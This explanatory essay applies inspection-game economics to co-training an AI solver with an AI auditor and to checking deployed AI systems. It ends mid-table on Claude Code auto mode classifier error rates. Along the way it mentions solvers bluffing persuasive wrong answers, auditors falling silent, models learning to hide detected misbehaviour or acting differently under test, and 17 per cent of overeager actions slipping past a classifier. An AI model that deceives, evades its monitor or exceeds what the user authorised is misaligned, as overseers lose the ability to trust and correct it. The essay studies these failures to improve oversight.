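Employers and employees usually deal with each other repeatedly. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) put 178 people at the University of Nottingham into fixed pairs of one employer and one employee for at least 70 rounds. Working cost the employee 15 points and earned the employer 40. The employer paid a wage of 20, but could withhold it from a shirker by paying 15 for an inspection. The penalty and the catch reward were therefore both 20, and in the one-round equilibrium employers inspect 75 per cent of the time and employees shirk 75 per cent of the time.

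In some treatments, the employer could also use up to five tokens after each round. Each token took 1 point from the employer and either took 3 from the employee or gave the employee 3. Some employers could use tokens only after an inspection, while others could use them after any round, because they could tell from their payoffs what the employee had done even if they hadn't inspected. A selfish employer playing a single round would never use a token, so the predicted rates stay at 75 per cent throughout.

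| Employer's extra powers | Inspection rate | Shirking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without tokens, employees shirked far less than predicted, and employers kept inspecting at a loss. At a shirking rate of 46 per cent, an inspection lost the employer about 6 points on average if inspections and shirking were unrelated from round to round. The employers may have expected an inspection to improve the employee's behaviour in later rounds, an effect the one-round formula leaves out. Nosenzo and colleagues show that patient partners can sustain an arrangement in which the employee works in most rounds and the employer does not inspect, because either side would lose if the other went back to the one-round equilibrium.

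Sanctions are the closest thing in this experiment to a larger penalty. Employers who could use them only after an inspection gave a caught shirker 2.1 sanction tokens on average, which raised the average penalty from 20 to 26.3. With that penalty, the formula for the inspection rate gives 57 per cent, and the observed rate was 56 per cent. The match may be luck, since the observed rate was not significantly different from the 70 per cent observed without tokens. The formula for the violation rate was badly wrong. Spending tokens makes catching a shirker less valuable to the employer, so under the formula shirking should have risen to 84 per cent, but it fell to 29 per cent.

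The sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat. Where employers could punish only after an inspection, employees who were caught shirking and punished with the full five tokens shirked again in the next round 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those given none. This does not prove that being punished has no effect, because employers may have saved the heaviest punishment for the most persistent shirkers.

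Rewards worked best when employers did not have to inspect first. In those sessions, employers rewarded 95 per cent of the employees who worked without being inspected, usually with all five tokens. When employers could use both rewards and sanctions, they relied mainly on rewards. But these rewards were unusually cheap, since the employee received three times what the employer spent. In sessions where each token was worth only 1 point to the employee and the employer had to inspect first, neither sanctions nor rewards made a significant difference. An employer who pays cash bonuses is closer to that case.

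### What people infer from a larger penalty

Employees usually know the penalty for padding a claim, but few know how many claims the employer checks. They might see a larger penalty as a sign that the employer takes padding seriously and checks more, or that it is relying on fear so that it can check less.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked people what they inferred. The experiment ran online with 675 participants in groups of three. One member, the potential taker, could keep 1,500 points, worth about 8.80 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection from five levels between 25 and 85 per cent, and higher levels cost more. The taker saw the sanction, which was 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points, but not the chance of detection. A detected taker also had to give up the 1,500 points, so F, the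 total loss if detected, ranged from 1,600 to 3,400 points.

In a third of the groups, the remaining member chose the sanction. In another third, the enforcer chose both the sanction and the chance of detection, and in the rest a computer drew the sanction at random. Before learning which sanction applied, each potential taker predicted the chance of detection at each of the four sanction levels, and could earn 2,000 points for a correct answer.

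Enforcers picked higher chances of detection for larger sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. Potential takers did not anticipate this pattern. Between the smallest and the largest sanction, their average expected chance of detection rose by 2.5 percentage points when another member chose the sanction and by 3.0 when the enforcer did, and fell by 5.3 when the computer did. These differences are small, but many potential takers did expect the sanction to matter. Of the 225 potential takers, 77 expected more detection at larger sanctions, 74 expected less, 44 expected no difference, and 30 showed no clear pattern.

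A larger penalty is therefore not a reliable sign of more or less inspection, but it still discouraged people from taking the money. Friehe and colleagues' statistical model implies that, when another member chose the sanction, about 74 per cent of people who expected a low chance of detection would take the money at a sanction of 100, compared with about 32 per cent at 1,300.

The enforcers' behaviour does not test Tsebelis's model, in which police inspect less when penalties rise, because these enforcers earned nothing for detecting anybody. A selfish enforcer would have chosen 25 per cent every time. They checked more because they wanted to protect the donation, to punish takers or to support a colleague's decision. There is also little evidence about the highest sanctions. Where another member chose the sanction, only 10 of the 77 groups had a sanction of 1,300 and only one had 1,900.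 Where the enforcer chose both the sanction and how often to check, strict people may simply have chosen more of each.

The finding about beliefs matters more for the expenses example. Suppose the employer doubles the penalty to 100 and cuts its checks from 20 to 10 per cent of claims without telling employees. Those who still expect a 20 per cent chance of a check will comply until they learn from experience that checks are less frequent. So the dip in violations after a penalty rises can last longer when nobody outside the office sees the inspection rate.

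### Predictions and results together

The table compares the directions of change. The predictions assume selfish people who treat each round as if it were the only one.

| Study | Change | Violations, predicted | Violations, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauhut | Larger penalty | Same | Fewer | Less | Less, by about a quarter of the predicted amount |
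| Rauhut | Larger catch reward | Fewer | Fewer | Same | More |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Sanctions after an inspection | Same | Fewer | Same | No significant change |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Rewards after an inspection | Same | Fewer | Same | No significant change |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Rewards at any time | Same | Fewer | Same | Less |
| Friehe and colleagues | Larger sanction, chosen by a person | Same | Fewer | Same | More |

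In the last row, violations should stay the same because a selfish enforcer always chooses the lowest chance of detection. At that chance, taking the money is profitable on average at every sanction.

The effects that the equilibrium predicts mostly appeared. Inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, and thieves stole less when inspectors had more to gain from catching them. But people also repeatedly responded to their own penalties and rewards, which the equilibrium does not predict.

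### Why people respond to their own penalty

Rauhut and Junker argue that larger penalties deter theft only because people's strategic reasoning is limited. Fully rational thieves and inspectors would cancel out the effect of a larger penalty. This contradicts the common assumption that punishment works because criminals are rational, and that weak deterrence shows that they are not.

Rauhut and Junker compared the Leipzig results with two computer simulations. In both, simulated thieves and inspectors remember how often the other side has inspected or stolen and choose what pays best. When they do this perfectly, the average rates match the equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker then added chance to each simulation. In the first, it distorts only the players' estimates of what the other side will do. In the second, it affects the whole decision, so players sometimes make the wrong choice even when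 their estimates are right. Only the second simulation could reproduce the observed rates, and it did so when chance had about as much weight as reasoning.

In the simulation, inspectors' mistakes can make a larger penalty effective. When the penalty rises, careless inspectors do not cut their checks all the way to 20 per cent. Stealing then loses money on average, so fewer people steal, even though the thieves are careless too.

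This explanation fits the data, but the test was lenient. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed. They also adjusted the weight of that randomness to fit the results they were trying to explain. A model in which half of each decision is random explains little about how people think.

A simpler reason for the inspectors' carelessness may be that they had too little money at stake to choose carefully. According to Rauhut's slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief but only 2 cents to an inspector. At the observed theft rates, an inspector gained about 3 cents on average from a check when the penalty was small and lost about 1 cent when it was large. Better-paid inspectors might have come closer to the predicted inspection rates, and the larger penalty might then have reduced theft less.

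Feelings about theft and punishment could also play a part. If inspectors get more satisfaction from seeing a thief lose 25 points than from seeing one lose 6, their reward for a catch grows with the penalty. Theft then falls when the penalty rises, as it does when an inspector keeps part of the fine. But the inspection rate should still drop to 20 per cent, and it stayed at about twice that. A dislike of risk among thieves doesn't explain the high inspection rate either, because inspectors would need to check even less than 20 per cent of the time to keep such thieves indifferent between stealing and not stealing. Mistakes or habit among inspectors account for both the lower theft rate and the extra inspections.

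People also don't always respond to their own penalty, even when nobody controls the chance of punishment. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) let participants steal from each other and varied the severity and probability of punishment. Comparing different people, they found more stealing under stronger deterrents, except when the deterrents were very strong. Selfish participants behaved as deterrence theory predicts, so the increase must have come from the others. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment on doubtful evidence, potential offenders responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to its size. Participants in Leipzig played 30 rounds and experienced the difference between the two penalties repeatedly, which may have made the size of the penalty matter more to them.

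### From frequent violations to rare ones

Violations were common in these experiments. The predicted rate was 50 per cent in the Leipzig penalty experiment and 75 per cent in Nottingham, compared with 5 per cent in the expenses example. Rarer violations give people fewer chances to learn. An inspector who checks half of all cases when half are thefts catches a thief about once in four rounds. An employer who checks 20 per cent of claims when 5 per cent are padded finds a padded claim about once in 100 claims, and has a 74 per cent chance of finding none in 30 claims. If people learned slowly in Leipzig, individual employers and employees will learn far more slowly from their own experience, and a change in the penalty may take years to have its full effect.

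Careless decisions also have different consequences when violations are rare. In Leipzig, a thief who chose at random stole half the time, which matched the predicted rate. In the expenses example, if one employee in ten decided by tossing a coin, they alone would pad 5 per cent of all claims. No penalty, however large, could push padding below the break-even rate, because these employees do not respond to penalties. Careless inspectors have the opposite effect. With a penalty of 100, an employer who checks slightly more than 10 per cent of claims deters everyone who weighs the risk, so even a fairly weak habit of checking is enough. Whether a larger penalty reduces rare violations therefore depends on whether potential violators or inspectors decide less carefully, and experiments with frequent violations cannot show which.

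The Nottingham results are the most encouraging evidence for a principal who worries that inspectors will stop checking. Employers inspected in 70 per cent of rounds, even though employees worked more than half the time, well above the 25 per cent at which an inspection breaks even. But the employers found a shirker in a large share of those inspections, which gave them encouragement to continue. The results don't show that an auditor would keep checking without that encouragement, after approving 200 correct claims in a row.

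The small stakes and the reliance on students also limit these results. The largest penalty in Leipzig was worth 2.50 euros, while an employee caught padding expenses may lose his job. Larger stakes give both sides a reason to think harder, which could bring them closer to the equilibrium and weaken the effect of the penalty. They could also frighten people more than the average loss justifies. The reliance on students is less of a concern for the effect of penalties on violations. Friehe and colleagues' participants ranged from 17 to 77 years old, and nearly a third were not studying, yet taking still fell as the sanction rose. However, their enforcers had no financial reason to catch anybody, so the wider sample does not show whether professional inspectors relax when penalties rise.

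A direct test would need payoffs that make only about 1 case in 20 a violation in equilibrium, such as an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 20 for each violation caught. It would also need many more rounds, because inspecting 20 per cent of 1,000 cases would catch only about 10 violations.

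## Training an AI model and its auditor together

Testing the theory on rare violations requires thousands of rounds and exact control over both sides' payoffs, both of which are impractical with students but routine in training AI models. Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton University trained two models against each other. The *solver* answers questions, and the *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answers.

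### Rewards in place of penalties and pay

The rewards in their basic model correspond to the quantities in the expenses example.

| Letter | Expenses example | Solver and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| g | gain from padding a claim | extra reward the solver gets from a wrong but persuasive answer |
| F | penalty | solver's reward when it is cleared or not audited, minus its reward when an audit goes against it |
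| b | catch reward | auditor's reward for auditing a wrong answer |
| c | inspection cost | auditor's cost for any audit |
| w | cost of a needless inspection | auditor's extra loss from auditing a right answer |

The equilibrium formulas are therefore the same as before. One difference is that whoever trains the models sets F, b, c and w directly, but not g. Agarwal and colleagues assume that g is left over from earlier training, in which human raters gave good marks to some plausible but wrong answers. The trainer cannot observe g, which may change during training.

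The word "incentive" does not imply that a model has information about its rewards or reasons about them. In training by reward, the model produces several outputs for the same task, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if this process makes the behaviour more probable. Announcing a larger penalty to such a model has no effect until training applies the penalty to outputs the model has produced. For the same reason, a reward for something the model never does has no effect.

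### Paying an auditor for every adverse verdict

In the basic model, an audit always reveals whether the answer was right. Many questions have no answer key, so Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a version in which a judge rules on the audited answers. The judge could be a person, another model, or a debate between models. It has a sensitivity t and a false-positive rate f. The solver is unreliable too. With probability ε, an honest attempt turns out wrong or a bluff turns out right. The solver then has a reason to be honest when

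a × (1 − 2ε) × (t − f) × F is at least g.

With F = 50, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an inspection rate of 23.5 per cent is enough if the solver never slips. If it slips 10 per cent of the time, the required rate rises to 29.4 per cent, because honest attempts are sometimes penalised and bluffs sometimes escape the penalty.

The auditor's pay changes in a less obvious way. It receives b whenever the judge rules against an answer, even if the judge is mistaken, and loses w whenever the judge clears one. If the judge rules against a share v of the audited answers, an audit brings the auditor

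v × b − (1 − v) × w − c = 40v − 2

with the usual values. This is zero at v = 5 per cent. Suppose every answer is right but the judge wrongly condemns 6 per cent of them. Each audit then earns the auditor 0.4, so it does best to audit everything.

Accidental errors make auditing even more profitable. If the solver always tries to be right but errs 10 per cent of the time, a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05 rules against 135 of every 1,000 answers, 45 of which are correct. Each audit earns the auditor 3.4. Constant auditing and an honest solver are then stable together, provided the penalty is large enough to deter dishonesty when every answer is audited. Penalties and inspection no longer conflict, but only because the auditor is rewarded for the judge's mistakes and for accidental errors that no penalty could prevent. Agarwal and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable wherever audits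 are expensive.

### The coding experiment

For their main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues chose programming tasks, where hidden tests show whether an answer is right. The solver and the auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the task and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that should fail if the program has a bug.

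Training used 3,609 tasks and lasted 80 outer rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps while the solver stayed fixed. In the adaptive version, a controller chose one of eight *reward profiles*, or lists of rewards and penalties, for each round. It judged the profiles by how well the two models then performed on a scale representing the principal's interests:

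| Outcome | Value to the principal |
|---|---|
| Right answer, not faulted | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, caught | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Right answer, wrongly faulted | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, not caught | −1.0 |

The controller used Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options of unknown value. The controller keeps an estimate for each profile, adds a random amount that is larger for profiles it has tried less recently, and picks the profile with the highest total.

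Agarwal and colleagues compared this version with three others. One kept the default profile throughout. Another, called fixed binary, used only rewards of 0 and 1. The last trained the solver alone, for the same total number of training steps. They ran each method once. The final column of the table shows wrong programs as a share of all outputs, including abstentions, on 200 tasks kept out of training. The adaptive run started at 61.9 per cent.

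| Method | Solver's reward for abstaining | For a wrong answer nobody catches | For a wrong answer that is caught | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.1 to 0.55 | −0.55 to 0.35 | −1.8 to −0.4 | 28.6% |
| Fixed default | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 59.8% |
| Fixed binary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | no auditor | 62.2% |

The solver received a reward of 1 for every right answer. The adaptive run ended with 52 per cent fewer wrong answers than the best of the other runs.

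The rewards explain much of the gap. In the last three rows, the reward for abstaining is no higher than the reward for an uncaught wrong answer, so a solver that will almost certainly fail loses nothing by guessing and might be right. Under the default rewards, a solver could lose by guessing only if the auditor was active, and the auditor in that run became inactive. The experiment therefore compares a solver that sometimes had a reason to abstain with three that had little or none.

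### Better answers or fewer answers

A solver can lower its share of wrong answers by solving more tasks or by attempting fewer. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues forced the final adaptive solver to attempt every task. It failed on 58 per cent of the validation tasks, not far below the 61.9 per cent at the start of training, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. It failed on 86 per cent of the tasks where it would normally have abstained.

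These figures allow a rough reconstruction for 1,000 tasks, ignoring programs that were cut off before the end.

| | Forced to answer | Free to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 420 | about 370 |
| Wrong answers | 580 | 286 |
| Abstentions | 0 | about 340 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from abstaining. The solver gave up about 50 right answers to avoid about 290 wrong ones. It chose when to abstain better than chance, leaving 286 wrong answers, whereas abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have left about 380. About 57 per cent of the programs it chose to write were right, compared with 42 per cent when it had to write one.

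The results were weaker on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The adaptive solver gave wrong answers on 56.75 per cent of 400 tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the fixed-binary solver. But when forced to answer, it failed on 85 per cent, nearly the same as the untrained model's 85.25 per cent. Training taught it which of these tasks to avoid but didn't make it noticeably better at solving them. It also solved fewer tasks than the fixed-binary solver.

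On the principal's scale, the adaptive pair scored below the untrained, fixed-binary and solver-only systems on LiveCodeBench. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its frequent abstentions, which no longer suited the harder tasks. The scale also contributes, because a caught error is worth 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1. A wrong answer is therefore worth more on average than an abstention if the auditor catches more than 73 per cent of errors. A principal who prefers an abstention to a caught error would need a different scale.

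### What the adaptive controller contributed

Agarwal and colleagues credit the adaptive choice of rewards for the improvement. But the controller used the eight profiles about equally often, each in 8 to 11 of the 80 rounds. Its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the random amounts it added typically exceeded 0.3, so they outweighed these differences. A run that rotated through the profiles in a fixed order might have done equally well.

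Mixing the profiles also changed the average rewards. Under the default profile, the solver earned 0.1 for either abstaining or giving an undetected wrong answer. Weighted by how often the controller used each profile, the average rewards were about 0.17 for abstaining and about 0.02 for an undetected wrong answer. Testing a fixed profile with these averages would show whether varying the rewards had any benefit of its own.

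Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the adaptive run, which makes the auditor's contribution easier to isolate. The starting pair scored −0.053 on the principal's scale. Replacing only the solver with its final version raised the score to 0.176, while replacing only the auditor raised it to 0.085. Replacing both raised it to 0.213, so the solver accounts for most of the gain. The final solver scored higher, at 0.286, with the auditor from round 22 than with the final auditor. Each score is based on only 400 outputs, so small differences mean little.

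The auditor's tests were also of limited use for repairing programs. When the adaptive solver retried with the auditor's feedback, it repaired 10 wrong programs and broke 13 right ones, while the fixed-binary pair repaired 15 and broke 4. In another run, a 3-billion-parameter auditor worked about as well with the larger solver, for a score of 0.17, which suggests that the auditor can be less capable than the model it checks.

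### The auditor that fell silent

The run with fixed default rewards came closest to the inspection paradox. At round 46, the auditor abstained 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, so the auditor had too little to gain from inspecting mostly correct programs.

However, most programs were wrong. The share of wrong answers on the validation tasks was still 59.8 per cent at the end of the run. At round 46, the pair scored −0.166 on the principal's scale, which counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1 when the auditor is silent. A negative score therefore means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones, and about 58 per cent were wrong if the solver never abstained.

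The default rewards for the auditor show whether silence made sense at such a rate.

| Auditor's output | Program is right | Program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0.05 | 0 |
| Test that the program passes | 0 | −0.15 |
| Test that the program fails | −1 | 1 |
| Not a valid test | −2 | −2 |

An auditor that wrote perfect tests would gain 1 from each wrong program and lose 0.05 on each right one, so it would break even when 4.8 per cent of programs were wrong. An auditor that caught every bug but also faulted every right program would break even at 51 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of the programs were wrong, so either auditor should have tested all of them. A shortage of bugs therefore cannot explain the auditor's silence on these tasks.

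A better explanation is that the auditor wrote poor tests and its own penalties made abstaining the safest option. Suppose its tests expose 30 per cent of bugs and wrongly fault 20 per cent of correct programs. When 60 per cent of programs are wrong, a test earns 0.037 on average and abstaining earns 0.02. If just 1 output in 100 is not a valid test, the average for testing falls to about 0.017, which is less than abstaining earns. These skill levels are invented, but they show how a small share of invalid outputs can make abstaining the better choice.

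The fixed-binary run, in which the auditor earned 1 for catching a bug or writing a test that a correct program passed and 0 otherwise, supports this explanation. The auditor could never lose by writing a test, and it stayed active even though the solver was wrong about as often as in the default run. The solver's penalty could affect the auditor only by changing the programs the auditor saw.

This evidence is limited because the two runs differed in the solver's rewards as well as the auditor's. The solver may also have done better on its training tasks than on the validation tasks, in which case the auditor would have trained on fewer bugs than these figures suggest. A proper test of the paradox would change only the solver's penalty for a caught error, for example from 1 to 2, and repeat each version several times. Of the eight profiles, the one closest to this test raised the penalty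 to 1.8 but also cut the reward for an undetected error from 0.1 to −0.2, and the controller mixed that profile with the others.

### Why a silent model can stay silent

Abstention can become a model's dominant response during training even when it is plainly the worse choice. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that gain 1 for a right answer, lose a fixed amount for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 4.5, for instance, a rational model would answer whenever it was at least 82 per cent sure.

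A trained model may stop answering altogether, because every penalty for failing a hard question lowers its general tendency to answer, even on questions it knows. Once it seldom answers, training has few answers to reward, so recovery can take a very long time. Trainers often add a term, called a KL anchor, that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens at the same rate as the reward signal, so it fails when the model has almost stopped answering.

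Che and colleagues confirmed this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 500 questions that it answered correctly about 95 per cent of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering them fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. This collapse did not happen when they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

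Agarwal and colleagues' training method makes such a trap harder to escape. It generates a group of eight outputs for each case and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread of rewards. Suppose seven auditor outputs are abstentions and the eighth is a test. The spread is then proportional to the difference between the test's reward and theirs, so dividing by it cancels out the size of that difference. The test scores +2.65 if it did better than abstaining and −2.65 if it did worse.

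Under the default rewards, a harmless test of a correct program earns only 0.05 less than abstaining, but in such a group it counts as heavily against testing as an invalid output with a penalty of 2. Only a test that exposes a real bug counts in favour of testing. An auditor that almost always abstains therefore moves back towards testing only if more than half its tests expose a bug. If 60 per cent of programs are wrong, it would have to catch 83 per cent of the bugs.

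The auditor would also have few chances to learn. If it abstains 99.7 per cent of the time on every program, all eight outputs are abstentions in about 98 per cent of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. Che and colleagues tested models that answer questions, so applying their result to an auditor is an extrapolation. Their result also explains why an auditor would stay silent better than it explains why the auditor fell silent.

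The same cancellation may explain another of the Princeton results. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5 per cent of validation outputs and on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. Answering everything and getting 30 per cent right would have earned three times as much. But in a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention scores +2.65, although its reward is only 0.1 higher than theirs. If the seven answers are right, the abstention scores −2.65, although its reward is 0.9 lower. When most tasks are too hard for the solver, the first case is more common, so training favours abstaining. Only 1 per cent of this solver's outputs were wrong answers, far below the adaptive solver's 28.6 per cent, so a low share of wrong answers is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the model solved.

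### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

A silent auditor is especially dangerous when there is no answer key, because its silence looks like approval. Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard, not yet tested, in which the judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the rest. The program makes the random draw after both models have finished, so neither can adjust its output to the draw. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can be penalised.

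Flagged answers are over-represented among those judged, so the judged answers are not a fair sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge makes no mistakes, and ρ is 10 per cent.

| | Answers | Wrong | Judged | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 940 | 20 | 94 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 154 | 32 | | 50 |

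Of the 154 judged answers, 32 (21 per cent) are wrong. The weighted estimate counts each reviewed but unflagged answer ten times, because it represents ten such answers, and on average it equals the true error rate of 5 per cent.

A smaller ρ requires fewer reviews but makes the estimate more variable. If the judge reviews only 1 per cent of the unflagged answers, it has an 82 per cent chance of finding none of the 20 missed errors, which gives an estimate of 3 per cent. If it finds one, that error counts as 100, and the estimate jumps to 13 per cent. If the judge makes mistakes, the method estimates how often the judge would call an answer wrong, which may differ from how often answers are wrong.

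Random review also deters the solver, because the solver faces an inspection rate of ρ even if the auditor never flags anything. If the penalty is 50 and the solver never slips, reviewing 23.5 per cent of answers is enough to deter it, as before. This works like an employer's commitment to an inspection rate, except that a training program has no incentive to skip the reviews when they stop finding errors.

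A perverse auditor can undo this deterrence. Suppose it flags every right answer and no wrong one, and ρ is 5 per cent. A wrong answer is then penalised 4.5 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.9), and a right answer 5 per cent of the time. Training would push the solver towards wrong answers, and increasing the penalty would strengthen this effect.

Review makes silence less attractive to the auditor as long as there are errors to miss. If the auditor loses 100 for each exposed miss and ρ is 10 per cent, the break-even violation rate in the standard example falls from 5 to 4 per cent. But if every answer is right, review never exposes a miss, and silence is still the auditor's best choice. Agarwal and colleagues liken their proposal to planted violations, but planted violations give an inspector something to find even when all the real cases are correct.

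### Why training may go in circles

Even a capable auditor with well-chosen rewards may never settle at the equilibrium. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) studied "follow the regularized leader", a large family of learning rules. A learner of this type adds up what each option would have earned so far and gives more weight to the options with higher totals, while a smoothing term discourages abrupt switches. Flokas and colleagues proved that such learners can reliably settle only where each player has a single best choice. In a mixed equilibrium, both players have several equally good options, so these learners cannot reliably settle there.

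The proof uses a set of slightly different starting totals. As the players learn, this set may stretch and bend, but its volume never changes. It therefore can't shrink towards a single point, as it would have to if the equilibrium attracted every nearby starting point.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) showed that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, almost every path the learners take returns repeatedly to very near where it started if the game has a mixed equilibrium. The expenses game is not zero-sum, but these learners respond only to the differences in payoff between their own options, and those differences are proportional to the ones in a zero-sum game. Its inspection and violation rates should therefore cycle too.

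Averages over a complete cycle still match the equilibrium, as Ishikawa and Fontanari found for people who copy one another. This doesn't help an AI developer much, because the developer has to release the models as they are at one moment. If training stops when the auditor has become lax and the solver has begun to exploit it, users get that pair of models rather than the average.

The rates do not always cycle. In the model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, they settle because the inspector adjusts immediately to the current violation rate. Training the auditor much longer than the solver in every round might have a similar effect. The proofs also concern players with a few options and idealised, continuous learning, which is very different from two language models taking turns to train. None of the published Princeton runs shows a clear cycle.

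Agarwal and colleagues argue that changing the rewards during training could hold the models near a point that is not an equilibrium, where the solver is right and the auditor seldom needs to act. This should work only if the rewards change before the models have fully adapted to them. But in their tests, 40 long rounds gave better results than 80 rounds of the usual length, and 160 short rounds gave the worst. They suggest that frequent changes left the controller with unreliable measurements. They ran each schedule only once, so it is hard to tell whether the adaptive rewards kept the models away from an equilibrium or just taught the solver when to abstain.

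### Other generators and checkers

Several other groups have trained a model that produces answers (a generator) together with one that checks them (a verifier). Most wanted more accurate answers and did not study whether the verifier actually checks. Their results mainly bear on whether a verifier has to keep learning as the generator improves.

Most of the evidence suggests that training a verifier together with the generator it checks works better than keeping the verifier fixed. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator changed, and performance was lower on all five benchmarks than when both were trained. In *V₁* (2026), a single model that learned to verify its own latest answers similarly outperformed one that practised on answers collected before training. A survey, *Trust but Verify!* (2025), adds that a verifier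 trained on poor answers from a fixed generator may learn to exploit quirks of those answers.

A frozen verifier can still be useful if the generator's reward does not depend on the verifier's approval. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the generator revised its answers using feedback from a frozen verifier, but its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known solution, so getting the verifier to approve a wrong answer would not have raised its reward. The generator's success rate after revision rose by 33 per cent in relative terms, and its success rate on the first attempt by about 30 per cent. By contrast, penalising a model only for the misbehaviour that a checker detects can teach it to hide that misbehaviour.

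Using the same model to produce and audit answers creates a conflict of interest. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model's rewards depend on its own yes-or-no verdicts about its answers, so training can raise the rewards just by making "yes" more likely. The method counters this with examples whose correct verdicts are known and with a penalty for saying "yes" too often to failing answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) instead rewarded a model only for verifying its answers correctly, and found that it became about as good at producing them as a model given ordinary training.

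Verifiers in such systems usually check every answer and receive a reward for the right verdict, with no penalty for checking. An imbalance between right and wrong answers can still distort their training. In *RL Tango* (2025), the generator's early answers were mostly wrong, so "wrong" was the correct verdict for nearly all the verifier's training examples, and its training could collapse unless the scoring accounted for the imbalance.

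The opposite imbalance appears when most answers are right. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are wrong and a verifier earns 1 for each correct verdict. Passing everything earns it an average of 0.95 per answer. Checking earns 0.9475 if it catches 90 per cent of wrong answers (t = 0.9) and rejects 5 per cent of right ones (f = 0.05). Training would therefore favour the verifier that passes everything, even though the reward deducts nothing for checking. Giving wrong answers as much total weight as right ones would correct this, since checking would then earn 0.925 and passing everything 0.5.

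Judging such pairs fairly is difficult because both models change at once. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) paired models from different stages of training, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but one model searched for evidence and the other answered from it. The paper measured accuracy only on questions where the search had succeeded, and that set of questions changed as the searcher trained. With the same answering model, overall accuracy was lower on evidence from later searchers, as if the searchers had become worse. But accuracy did not fall on questions for which earlier searchers had already found good evidence. An auditor's catch rate can mislead in the same way, because a solver that learns to abstain on hard tasks changes the set of errors left for its auditor to find.

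## Inspecting deployed AI systems and the companies that build them

Once a developer has released a trained model, a penalty no longer changes it directly, because the model stays the same until the developer retrains it. Someone who catches it deleting the wrong files can block the deletion, restrict what the model may do from then on, or send the case to the developer for the next round of training. A fine could still strongly affect the company that built the model, which has money to lose and can change its conduct when it expects an inspection.

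If an unchanging model commits a violation in 1 action out of 10,000, that rate stays the same however many of its actions are checked. The model can therefore be treated like the weather, which Tsebelis warned against doing with a rational opponent. There is no mixed equilibrium, and inspection is worthwhile only for the harm it stops and the information it gives the developer. The comparison fails if a model behaves differently when its inputs contain signs of a test, a risk that *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) discusses. It also fails for people who try to misuse the model, because they can look for actions that nobody checks.

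### What published error rates count

Claude Code is a programming tool in which Anthropic's Claude models run commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve risky commands. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks these commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier.

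Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for three sets of actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds later tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Error | Rate | Cases behind the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions |
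| Overeager action missed | 17% | 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted |
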